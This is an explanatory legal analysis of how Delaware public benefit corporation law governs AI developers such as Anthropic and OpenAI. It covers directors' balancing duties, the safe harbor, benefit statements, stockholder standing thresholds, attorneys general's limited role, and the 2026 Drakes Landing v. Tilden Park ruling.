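# Enforcing the public benefit duties of AI companies: gaps in benefit corporation law and proposed fixes

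## What a public benefit corporation is and which AI developers use the form

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding document names a benefit to people other than its stockholders, and whose directors must weigh that benefit alongside profit. Delaware, where many of the largest US companies incorporate, has offered the form since August 2013, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). Most other states have a version, usually called a "benefit corporation". *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, a yearly survey by the Grunin Center at New York University's law school, gives the number of states as 41 in one chart and 42 in another; it lists eight states without such a law, which fits the higher figure. The center confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations, more than 3,000 of them in Colorado, but could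 verify public data in only 13 jurisdictions. It found no comprehensive public list for Delaware, which it expects to be among the states with the most benefit corporations.

Few PBCs are publicly traded. Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) lists the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems. All three are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, the two AI developers that now use the form. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its offering price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.1 trillion based on outstanding shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

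People often confuse the form with "B Corp" certification, which the nonprofit B Lab gives to businesses that meet its social and environmental standards. A company can be certified without being a benefit corporation, and a Delaware PBC does not need to be certified.

### Charters, duties and lawsuits

Founders create a corporation by filing a charter, formally called a certificate of incorporation, with a state. The charter sets out the company's purpose, its classes of stock and the votes each class carries. Anthropic's charter, for example, sets the voting thresholds for changing the powers of the trust that elects some of its directors, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a reader who obtained the document from Delaware.

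A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Directors owe one to the corporation and its stockholders, and Akin Gump says it has traditionally meant maximizing stockholder value. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that when Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, its directors would have breached their duty by refusing a price so far above their advisers' valuation, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. Had Twitter been a PBC, its board could have weighed factors besides price. The duty to stockholders is strictest in a sale like this one. In day-to-day business, Delaware courts give the directors of any corporation considerable discretion, and a board can usually defend spending on safety or charity as good for the company in the long run.

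Directors who breach their duties may harm the corporation, but they also decide whether it sues. A derivative suit addresses this problem by letting a stockholder bring the claim on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. For example, if directors sold a subsidiary to a friend at half its value, a stockholder could sue them derivatively to recover the other half for the company.

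Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, one share can be enough for a derivative suit if the plaintiff meets the other conditions. According to a casebook on H2O, a platform for open course materials, the general rule sets no minimum holding, but the PBC law requires at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Someone with ten Anthropic shares, worth $830 at the offering price, therefore has no standing on her own to sue over how the directors balance profit and mission.

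### Corporation, PBC and charity

Directors of an ordinary corporation have no legal duty to follow whatever ideals they hold. Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, but Ortutay notes that the motto was not legally binding.

When a PBC's charter includes such an aim, directors must take it into account. *Public Benefit Corporations*, the part of the Delaware Code that governs the form, requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. The statute does not rank these interests. A board can cite this duty as a legal defense if stockholders object to its giving up profit for the mission, but it can also describe a decision that favors profit as a balance.

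A charity has no stockholders to pay, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, so the mission comes first. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and kept this priority when it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the subsidiary's operating agreement, which gave the duty to the mission precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". When OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC, the dispute centered on the difference between putting the mission first and balancing it against other interests. Page Hedley, a former employee who opposed the plan, told Frazier that OpenAI had a legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profit and would lose it under the proposal's default terms. Hedley made the objection in May 2025, before the two attorneys general involved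 had negotiated their conditions for the change.

| | Ordinary corporation | Delaware PBC | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI Foundation |
| What directors must serve | Stockholders' financial interests | A balance of stockholders, people affected and the stated benefit | The charitable mission |
| Who can enforce the mission | Nobody, since the law imposes none | Stockholders above the ownership threshold | Chiefly the attorney general |
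| Regular account of the mission | No duty to give one | A statement to stockholders at least every two years | A yearly public filing with the tax authority |

State attorneys general oversee charities because charities have no owners. If the directors of a charity for cancer patients spend its money on themselves, there are no stockholders to sue them, and the patients are too many and too loosely defined to bring the case. US law therefore has the state's attorney general act for the public, and the Grunin Center calls attorneys general the principal regulators of charitable entities. According to Frazier, OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit was in effect a contract with California and Delaware, under which it got the advantages of the form, such as tax exemption, in return for keeping to its mission.

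A PBC has stockholders, and Delaware's legislature left enforcement to them. Directors owe no duty to a member of the public merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders who own enough stock may sue over how directors balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, and the PBC statute gives attorneys general no role. A public purpose alone does not make a PBC's assets charitable. Its money comes from investors who expect a return, so a public official has no charitable fund to protect. An attorney general can still pursue a PBC for fraud or unfair business practices, as with any company, but those powers are not a general power to enforce its mission.

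It is odd to depend on stockholders to protect everybody else, because the claim they would bring is often that the board has favored stockholders too much. An investor who wins may end up with a less valuable investment. Some will sue anyway, because they bought the stock for the sake of the mission or think that neglecting it will hurt the company later. Leaving enforcement to stockholders does have advantages. They have money at stake and can follow the company closely, and a minimum holding keeps out people who sue over every unpopular decision in the hope of a settlement.

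OpenAI combines a charity with a PBC. The charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group PBC and held 26% of its equity when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Because of the charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could attach conditions to the restructuring. The Grunin Center expects such scrutiny to grow as other AI companies that are PBCs, including Anthropic, become larger and more influential. That seems legally doubtful, because Anthropic is not a charity and has no charitable parent, so the power the attorneys general used over OpenAI does not clearly apply to it. The center also cautions, more persuasively, that OpenAI's size and visibility probably explain the conditions as much as any system of enforcement does, and that a smaller company that drifted from its mission might attract no attention.

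### Why Delaware law governs companies in California

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, lists a San Francisco address and Delaware as the state of incorporation. Of the two, only the state of incorporation matters for directors' duties, because U.S. courts generally follow the internal affairs rule, under which that state's law governs relations among a company, its directors and its stockholders. A California judge hearing a claim that Anthropic's directors had ignored the public benefit would apply Delaware's statute, even though California has its own benefit corporation law. Without this rule, a company with stockholders and offices in many states could face conflicting rules on what its board owes to the same people.

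The rule covers only a company's internal governance. California can regulate how a Delaware company treats its workers and customers in California, and its attorney general can act over charitable assets in the state, as happened with OpenAI. But a legislator who wants to change the duties that directors of Anthropic and OpenAI Group owe to their companies' stated missions has to start with Delaware law. The rule also lets a company largely choose which state's law applies, since founders may incorporate in any state and the company can later reincorporate in another. xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, incorporated in Nevada, so Nevada's benefit corporation law applied to it instead.

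### The AI developers and their stated benefits

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, has recorded the legal forms of eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are Delaware PBCs. xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation from April 2023 until May 2024, when it amended its charter to end that status. Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are ordinary for-profit businesses or parts of such businesses.

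Anthropic gives its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term ...". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's 2021 charter, which then gave the aim as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic has no equivalent to the mission statements in OpenAI's yearly tax filings, because a PBC does not make the public filings that a nonprofit must.

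The mission of OpenAI Group, and of the foundation that controls it, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) "benefits all of humanity". While xAI was a benefit corporation, its charter committed it to a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to the Future of Life Institute.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) attributes the unusual structures at all three companies to concern about AI safety. These structures differ from those of a typical start-up, where venture capital firms buy preferred shares and insist on board seats, which gives them influence over decisions as large as the sale of the company. Founders who fear that investors will push them to release a dangerous product have a reason to want directors with legal protection if they refuse.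 But that protection helps only if directors want to use it, and Fan and Nguyen ask whether the structures achieve their declared aims.

The stated benefits are also very broad. A board could plausibly defend almost any product as good for humanity in the long term, and the experts Ortutay interviewed thought Anthropic's arrangements left it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently when the US Department of War offered them contracts that gave it significant discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused in order to keep what it saw as protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed, with an extra restriction of its own, and argued that a good future requires AI developers to work closely with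 the government. The Grunin Center concludes that the benefit corporation form did not act as a constraint in this case. One comparison cannot show that it never would, and two boards may honestly weigh the same interests differently. But neither company's stated benefit seems to contain a rule that would have settled whether to sign.

An enforcement gap exists when directors have a duty to the public benefit but no one outside the board has both the power and a reason to enforce it. For any company, statute or proposal in this field, the size of the gap depends on four questions. The first is who can sue: stockholders, a public official, or the people the company affects. The second is what they can sue over, since a court may be able to review a missing report or a conflict of interest more readily than a judgment about humanity's long-term good. The third is what information they have,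 since a plaintiff who cannot see how the board weighed the mission will struggle to show that it failed to do so. The fourth is whether the company can end the duty by giving up its public benefit corporation status, as xAI did after thirteen months.

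## Delaware's statute: who can sue, over what, and what must be reported

Delaware's rules for PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of its corporation law. A dispute over a neglected mission would mostly involve section 362 (the stated benefit), section 365 (directors' duties), section 366 (reporting) and section 367 (lawsuits). On other matters, a PBC follows the same law as any other Delaware corporation. The legislature passed the rules in 2013 and loosened them in 2015 and 2020. Its latest changes to the corporation law took effect in August 2026 and affect only sections 242, 275 and 312, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

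In *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook*, Alexander (2016) explains how he understood the original statute, which he helped draft. He draws on his time as chair of the bar committee that recommends changes to Delaware's corporation law. He is well informed but not neutral, because by 2016 he worked for B Lab, which had lobbied states to pass benefit corporation laws.

### What directors have to do

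A company becomes a PBC through its charter, which under section 362 must identify it as a PBC in the heading and name one or more "specific public benefits" in the statement of purpose. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders, so making a dangerous technology less dangerous qualifies. No official has to approve the benefit.

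The statute sets no standard for how specific the benefit must be. Alexander advises companies to choose a benefit narrower than the general good but broad enough to survive a change in the business. For example, a company that feeds schoolchildren should name nutritious meals for schoolchildren and leave out how it delivers them. He suggests that the drafters may have thought the interests of everyone a company affects were too broad a standard to hold directors to, and that a named aim would be harder for directors to avoid.

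The public benefits that Anthropic and OpenAI Group have chosen weaken this mechanism, because their beneficiary, humanity, is about as broad as the interests that may have worried the drafters. A court that could tell whether a company had stopped serving school meals would struggle to tell whether one had stopped benefiting humanity.

Section 365(a) imposes the balancing duty. The model law that many other states adopted requires directors to "consider" the various interests. Delaware's statute uses "balance" instead, which some lawyers think requires directors to give each interest at least some weight. On this reading, a board that ignored the mission would breach the duty, but one that gave it very little weight might not. Alexander thinks this reading is probably right, though he doubts that the difference in wording matters much in practice.

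Section 365(b) limits who directors owe duties to under the PBC provisions. If a criminal uses a developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital cannot claim that the directors owed it a duty to balance profit and safety properly. It may still have a claim under other law, such as negligence, because the subsection rules out only duties that would arise from those provisions.

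The safe harbor in the same subsection protects a director whose balancing decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is easy to meet because it requires only that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. According to Alexander, this language codifies the business judgment rule. Under that rule, Delaware courts presume that directors' business decisions are sound unless a plaintiff shows a reason to doubt the process.

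Suppose an AI developer's safety staff think a model could help someone make a pathogen. The directors read the staff's evaluation, question two outside experts and vote to release the model with a filter. None of them has a side deal that depends on the release. A judge who would have voted against the release must still let the decision stand, because some sensible people would have approved it. The result could change if the board had never seen the evaluation, or if a director owned the company selling the filter. Alexander therefore describes the balancing requirement as largely procedural. A court applied the safe harbor in 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*.

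### Conflicts of interest and damages

A director who owns stock in the company gains when the board favors profit. Under Section 365(c), however, owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest unless it would in an ordinary corporation. If a director with a million shares votes for a product launch that she expects to add $10 to the share price, she stands to gain $10 million but still counts as disinterested. *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020) added this rule.

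The rule has a sensible basis, since Delaware law generally treats directors' stock as a sign that they share the stockholders' interests. Many companies also pay directors partly in stock, so the safe harbor would protect hardly any directors if owning stock were enough to disqualify them. But the reasoning works less well in a PBC, where the complaint is likely to be that directors put the stockholders' interests ahead of everyone else's. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2020 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2020) points out that, without the rule, a plaintiff could have argued that directors who own stock presumably favored stockholders' financial interests when balancing them against the others.

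Section 365(c) also limits directors' financial liability. Section 102(b)(7) lets any Delaware corporation adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or acts "not in good faith". Under section 145, whether a company may pay its directors' legal costs can also depend on good faith. Section 365(c) provides that, if a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to meet the balancing requirement is neither disloyal nor in bad faith under those two sections. A charter with the usual clause will therefore normally protect a director who neglected the mission from paying damages.

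The protection may be incomplete, because section 102(b)(7) separately excludes "intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law" and section 365(c) does not mention that exclusion. A plaintiff with evidence that directors deliberately ignored the balancing duty could argue that they knowingly violated the law and should pay damages. The directors would reply that the legislature cannot have meant the very next phrase of section 102(b)(7) to remove the protection it had just given them.

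The protection in section 365(c) applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides", so founders who want stricter rules can write them into the charter. A charter could state, for example, that directors act in bad faith if they approve a major release without considering its effect on the stated benefit. Directors who did so could then owe damages, and the company might be unable to cover their costs. Using this exception requires no new legislation, though it might make directors harder to recruit. It also leaves the safe harbor in place and doesn't give anyone new the right to sue.

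Before 2020, directors had this protection only if the company wrote it into its charter, as Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains. Alexander had advised every PBC to consider such a clause, so the change probably made little difference to well-advised companies. At other companies, directors gained the protection without any decision by the founders.

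Alexander thought a plaintiff could win only by proving one of two things. The first was that the directors had stopped pursuing one of the three interests, or had pursued it so weakly that they were consciously disregarding it. The second was that they had made a trade-off no rational person would make. Unless there was a conflict of interest, he expected that the plaintiff would have to ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, rather than money. The value of an injunction depends on timing, because a court can halt a planned sale of the company but cannot recall a model after the developer has published it for anyone to download.

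### The benefit statement

A PBC must give its stockholders a benefit statement at least every two years. Section 366(b) lists four things that it must contain:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects;
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
- objective facts, based on those standards, about how far the company has met the objectives;
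- an assessment of its success.

An AI developer might set the objective of making its models less useful to people who want to build biological weapons. Its standard could be the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses in a fixed test. In the statement, the developer would then report each model's results and whether its board considers them good enough.

The third item is the most demanding because it requires facts as well as opinions. But the board chooses the objectives and standards and judges its own success. Section 366 would let the board choose a test that the company's models already pass, or replace the test two years later. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) notes that Delaware makes third-party evaluation optional, while many other states require it. Section 366(c) lets a company's charter or bylaws require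 outside certification, more frequent statements or publication.

Many other states require a public report, usually every year. Delaware requires a company to send its statement only to stockholders, and the company need not file it with any state office. This matters less once a company is listed, because anyone can buy a share and receive the statement, and section 366 does not forbid stockholders to pass it on. In a private company, the stockholders are mostly founders, employees and investment funds, and they may have signed confidentiality agreements, so the public could learn little about the company's mission.

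### The ownership threshold

The legislature rewrote section 367 in 2020. The earlier version, the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), provided that stockholders with the minimum holding "may maintain a derivative lawsuit" to enforce the balancing duty, and did not mention any other plaintiff or type of suit. The Delaware Code now prohibits any action to enforce the duty, "including any individual, derivative or any other type of action", unless the plaintiffs own enough stock.

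The official synopsis of the 2020 act describes the change as a clarification, but the change ruled out some arguments. Under the old text, a stockholder with one share might have claimed that the failure to balance had harmed her personally, and argued that the minimum holding applied only to derivative suits, not to individual claims like hers. The new text requires the same minimum holding for both.

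It also affects PBCs that are subsidiaries. Stockholders of a parent company can sometimes sue over wrongs to a subsidiary, in a double derivative suit. Alexander thought stockholders of an ordinary parent might be able to use such a suit to enforce a subsidiary's public benefit, although it would be difficult and might look like a way around the minimum holding. The present wording appears to rule this out, because the plaintiffs must own shares in "the corporation". That most naturally means the PBC itself, and the parent's stockholders usually own no shares in it.

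In a private company, the minimum holding needed to sue is 2% of the outstanding shares. This rule still applies to OpenAI Group because OpenAI has delayed its public offering. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which relies on unnamed sources for the later figure. Two percent is about $17 billion at the March valuation and $25 billion at the November one.

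Few investors own that much of one company. The first part of OpenAI's November round raised roughly $11 billion from a group that included Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price. If all the investors pooled the shares they had just bought, they would own about 0.9% of OpenAI, less than half the minimum. Some of them may qualify through earlier purchases. The OpenAI Foundation's much larger stake would meet the threshold, but the foundation could replace directors it disagreed with instead of suing them.

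Anthropic's stockholders faced a similar barrier until the company went public in November 2026. Its last private funding round, in May, valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. Since the listing, stockholders have needed only $2 million worth of shares to sue.

| Company and date (2026) | Valuation or share price | Smallest holding that qualifies |
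|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | $852 billion, private | About $17 billion of stock |
| OpenAI, November | $1.25 trillion, private | About $25 billion of stock |
| Anthropic, May | $965 billion, private | About $19 billion of stock |
| Anthropic, offering price | $83 a share | 24,097 shares |
| Anthropic, 25 November low | $73.85 a share | 27,082 shares |
| Anthropic, 3 December high | $122.18 a share | 16,370 shares |

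The figures for private companies assume that every share has the same value and that the valuation covers only outstanding shares, but either assumption could be wrong. Investors in private companies often buy preferred shares, which can be worth more than common stock. Valuations may also be "fully diluted", which means that they include shares people have a right to acquire but do not yet own. Anthropic's offering price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis but only about $1.1 trillion for the outstanding shares, which are the ones that section 367 counts. If the same ratio held for the private valuations, each minimum would be about a quarter lower but still above $10 billion.

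Going public therefore cut the minimum holding at Anthropic by a factor of nearly 10,000. Stockholders can also pool their shares, so a thousand people with $2,000 each would qualify. They must meet the threshold on the day they file. A group with 16,370 shares would have met it at the December high but fallen short at the November low, when its shares were worth about $1.2 million.

Under section 327, a plaintiff in a derivative suit must generally have owned stock at the time of the decision she challenges, so a critic who reads about a reckless release cannot then buy stock and sue over it. The plaintiff must also ask the board to act first or show why asking would be futile. At a listed company, these conditions and the safe harbor are probably greater obstacles than the $2 million minimum stockholding.

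### Suits over a missing statement

Section 367's ownership threshold applies only to suits to enforce the balancing duty in section 365(a). The duty to provide a benefit statement is in section 366(b), so the threshold does not seem to apply to a suit to compel one. The heading of section 367, "Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a)", supports this reading. If Anthropic let two years pass without a statement, a stockholder with a single share could plausibly ask a court to order one.

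Section 366 does not expressly let stockholders sue, but a company's objection on that ground would be weak. The section requires the company to provide the statement to its stockholders, and that duty would mean little if they could not enforce it. The section also sets no penalty, which matters more, because a company that has ignored the requirement may lose only its legal costs when a court orders it to comply.

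A suit over a poor statement would be harder to win than one over a missing statement. A judge can see whether a statement contains any standards or any facts based on them. But if the plaintiff argues that the standards are too lenient, the company will answer that she is challenging how the board balanced competing interests, and that she needs $2 million in stock to do so. A complete statement could still help larger stockholders by giving them a record of what the board said it was trying to achieve.

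### Attorneys general

Under the 2019 text, an attorney general could have argued that allowing some stockholders to sue did not bar everyone else from suing. The current text makes that argument harder because it covers every type of action and requires the plaintiffs to own shares, and an attorney general who sues for the public owns none.

Section 367 could still be read more narrowly, as applying only to stockholders, because the types of action it names are ones that stockholders bring and its last sentence concerns the rules for derivative suits. Courts also sometimes presume that a general statute does not bind the state unless it mentions the state. But even if a judge accepted these points, the attorney general would need another legal basis for the suit. The PBC provisions do not supply one, and under section 365(b) directors do not owe members of the public a duty to balance. Alexander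 regarded stockholder suits as the "sole mechanism" for enforcing the duty even under the old text. An attorney general who sued over the balance today would probably lose.

A state could still sue as a stockholder. A public pension fund with $2 million in Anthropic shares would meet the threshold, and section 367 does not exclude public bodies that own stock. But the fund's trustees would have to justify the suit as good for its pensioners, so this route would be an imperfect substitute for a power to act for the public.

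Delaware's attorney general has an older power, under Section 284, to ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any Delaware corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its corporate powers. The court, which hears most Delaware corporate disputes, can then appoint someone to wind up the company's affairs if it agrees. Attorneys general have seldom used the power against working businesses, and the courts have reserved it for serious and sustained wrongdoing, such as continuing fraud or repeated violations of the law.

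This is a poor fit for a company that gradually pays less attention to its mission. Each step may be a lawful decision that the safe harbor protects, and it is hard to see how a series of protected decisions amounts to abuse. If the attorney general argued that the company had persistently failed to balance competing interests, its lawyers would reply that the suit was in effect an action to enforce section 365(a), which section 367 forbids.

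Forfeiture could also harm the people the mission is meant to help. Once the company had paid its creditors, its remaining assets would ordinarily go to the stockholders, because a PBC's assets do not belong to a charity. An AI developer's models and computing contracts could go to a buyer with no public benefit in its charter. The power is better suited to a company that called itself a PBC only to deceive investors or customers. An attorney general might also use the threat of forfeiture to negotiate, but a company has little reason to fear a penalty that a court is very unlikely to impose.

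### The case for relying on stockholders

When B Lab first approached the bar committee that went on to write the statute, Alexander recalls, the reaction was "far from positive". Members thought ordinary laws and regulations would better protect society and the environment. They also feared that wider duties would give boards too much discretion, which managers could misuse to resist a hostile takeover. Delaware's governor and secretary of state encouraged the committee to reconsider, and meetings with entrepreneurs and investors persuaded it to support the new corporate form. The statute it recommended widened directors' duties but left enforcement with stockholders.

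The members' fear about discretion is a version of an old argument in corporate law that directors answerable to everyone may be answerable to no one. A board that delays a profitable model can tell stockholders it was protecting the public, and if it then cuts safety staff, it can tell the public it was protecting the stockholders' investment. Directors have fewer excuses when they serve only one group. Letting only stockholders sue preserves some of that discipline, since they have a financial reason to object if directors use the mission to hide incompetence.

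Open standing would also be difficult for a company whose stated beneficiary is humanity, because anyone could sue it. A patient could sue to force the release of a model that might speed up medical research, and someone who feared the same model could help terrorists could sue to stop it. The company would have to defend both cases, as well as any nuisance suits filed in the hope of a settlement. Alexander describes the 2% minimum as a way to ensure that only stockholders with "an appreciable ownership" can sue.

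He also gives a reason some investors might want to enforce a mission. Pension funds and mutual funds own shares in most large companies, so they lose when one company makes money by harming the others. A fund with a small stake in an AI developer and large stakes in other companies would be worse off if that developer caused a serious accident. This makes stockholders more plausible defenders of the public than they first appear, but large funds rarely sue the companies they own, and they would share any gains from suing with every other investor.

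These arguments are stronger as a case against universal standing than as a case for the present threshold. A court or public official could screen out nuisance suits without considering how much stock the plaintiff owned. It is also unclear why a serious claim should require a $25 billion stake in one company and a $2 million stake in another. The existing system can also leave directors answering to no one. If the stockholders are content with a board that neglects the mission, nobody else can challenge how it balances competing interests, and the board has the wider discretion that the committee feared.

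### Entering and leaving the form

A company can escape the balancing duty by giving up PBC status, and the 2020 amendments made this easier. The original law required approval from 90% of every class of stock for an ordinary corporation to become a PBC. Akin Gump reported in 2013 that leaving required two-thirds, while Potter Anderson later wrote that the 90% rule applied in both directions. Akin Gump's account is probably more reliable, since it described the law when it was new. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) and the repealed text in the 2020 act show that from 2015 the requirement was two-thirds each way. Since July 2020, a company has needed only a majority of the outstanding voting stock to enter or leave, unless its charter sets a higher figure.

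The official synopsis of the 2020 act notes the lower vote but does not explain it. The law firm Potter Anderson attributes the 2015 reduction partly to concern that companies could not get 90% approval. Another firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, explains that the original hurdles were meant to protect stockholders, because a PBC's directors no longer have to put stockholders' returns first. After several years' experience, and as interest in sustainability grew, people questioned whether companies needed those protections in a corporation law that otherwise lets them choose their own governance.

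The legislature also abolished the special appraisal right for stockholders who opposed a conversion to a PBC. An appraisal right lets a stockholder ask a court to set the fair value of her shares and make the company pay it in cash. Richards, Layton & Finger thought this right had severely restricted conversions, because few private companies would risk having to make such payments. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, listed companies had been exempt since 2015.

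These are good reasons for making it easier to become a PBC, but they do much less to justify making it easier to stop being one. When an ordinary company becomes a PBC, its investors lose the promise that directors will put returns first, and a high vote requirement guards against that. When a PBC gives up its status, people who relied on its mission lose a protection, and many of them have no vote. The legislature treated the two changes alike. The abolished appraisal right, by contrast, had applied only when a company became a PBC, so an investor who had bought shares because of the mission had no such right if the company later dropped it.

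Suppose a PBC has 100 million voting shares and holders of 80 million take part in a vote on leaving PBC status. Under the old rule, supporters needed about 66.7 million votes, or 83% of those taking part. They now need just over 50 million, or about 63%. Voting shares that are not voted still count against the change, so leaving is harder than it would be if it required only a majority of votes cast. Non-voting stock does not count at all. Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy $26 billion of such stock from Anthropic at its offering, according to Oreskovic. Section 367 refers to "outstanding shares" without requiring them to carry votes, so these partners may be able to sue over the mission even though this stock gives them no vote on whether to keep it.

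The same majority can change the stated benefit while keeping the company a PBC. The old section 363 also required two-thirds approval for this, but the legislature repealed that rule. A board that found its stated benefit inconvenient could propose vaguer wording, and holders of a majority of the voting stock could approve it.

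## Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park: a 2026 ruling on what a stockholder suit can achieve

A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of a PBC's directors on 29 July 2026, thirteen years after the state created the PBC. Until then, PBCs had no direct guidance from case law, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit by stockholders of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends international students money to study in the United States. The plaintiffs owned nearly 30% of the company, about fifteen times the minimum for a suit over the balancing duty, but they lost before the evidence-gathering stage. Their complaint was about the price of their shares, so their defeat is only indirect evidence of how a suit over a neglected mission would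 go.

### The rescue of MPower

The facts come from Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*. He took them mostly from the complaint, as a judge must when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so most are allegations rather than findings.

MPower had lent more than $600 million since its founding, but at the start of 2025 it was short of cash. Its lenders required it to hold at least $17 million on 31 January. In October 2024 it had hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but the effort failed. Two funds, Tilden Park and King Street, then offered to help. MPower already owed them nearly $109 million. Together they owned 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of its nine directors.

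The funds first offered $15 million. On 30 January, one day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added an option to convert their existing debt into shares at $2.04 each. They later increased that price to $2.25; investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Conversion would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to nearly 85% and cut everyone else's from 74.5% to 15%.

The board approved the terms the next day but kept the right to look for a better deal. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board gave the decision to a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, which it told to look for similar financing with much less dilution. Other lenders and investors had nine days to study MPower's records and bid. The plaintiffs said that Gordian never approached obvious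 candidates such as the student lender Sallie Mae, and that it turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered to raise $20 million.

MPower's chief executive and a lawyer for the company both recommended putting the deal to a stockholder vote. Phillip Riese, who later sat on the committee, had said in January that any dilutive deal should go to a vote. One of Tilden Park's directors objected. In March, stockholders with more than half the shares wrote to the board to oppose the deal and ask for a vote, but the committee approved it on 28 March without one. The funds agreed to lend about $28 million and gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new debt, mergers and the hiring or firing of managers.

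Dilution on this scale can also take away a stockholder's right to sue alone over the mission. The plaintiffs' combined stake would shrink to about 6%, still above the 2% minimum, but a stockholder who had owned 5% of MPower would end up with about 1% and need other stockholders to join the suit. AI developers that raise money by issuing large amounts of new stock could unintentionally push their critics below the minimum in the same way.

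### The duty to get the best price

When directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation sell control of it, the Revlon rule, named after a 1986 case about the cosmetics company, requires them to seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. Courts also apply "enhanced scrutiny" to the sale, meaning they check whether the directors acted reasonably instead of presuming they did.

Both sides seemed to accept that the duty to maximize the price would have covered the financing if MPower had been an ordinary corporation. Cook held that this duty does not bind PBC directors, because they cannot both give priority to price and balance it against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, had argued in 2014 that the PBC statute had this effect. Even the plaintiffs conceded that a court would have to modify the duty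 for a PBC.

Suppose two companies bid for an AI developer that is a PBC. One offers $100 a share and plans to close the safety team, while the other offers $95 and promises to keep it. An ordinary corporation's board would normally have to accept the higher offer, but a PBC's board is allowed to accept the lower one. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that some lawyers call the form a "sweet pill" for this reason, a play on the "poison pill" that companies use to deter hostile takeovers.

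But the board may also take the $100 and explain that it gave more weight to the stockholders. The holding protects directors who want to put the mission ahead of price, but it does not require other directors to do so. It also may not be binding, because the safe harbor was enough to decide the case and, according to Morrison Foerster, the court did not rely on its conclusions about Revlon.

### How Cook applied the safe harbor

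To get past the safe harbor, the plaintiffs had to allege facts from which Cook could reasonably infer that the committee's decision was uninformed or conflicted, or that no person of sound judgment would approve it. The PBC statute does not assign this burden, which Cook took from a recent decision about section 144, a different safe harbor in Delaware's corporation law.

The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested, so the remaining question was whether it was informed, a term the statute does not define. Under the business judgment rule, directors count as uninformed only if they were grossly negligent, which in Delaware corporate law is close to recklessness. Under enhanced scrutiny, they count as uninformed if their efforts to inform themselves were outside the range of reasonableness. Cook did not choose between the two standards, because he thought the plaintiffs' claim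 failed under both. The plaintiffs had admitted that they could not show gross negligence.

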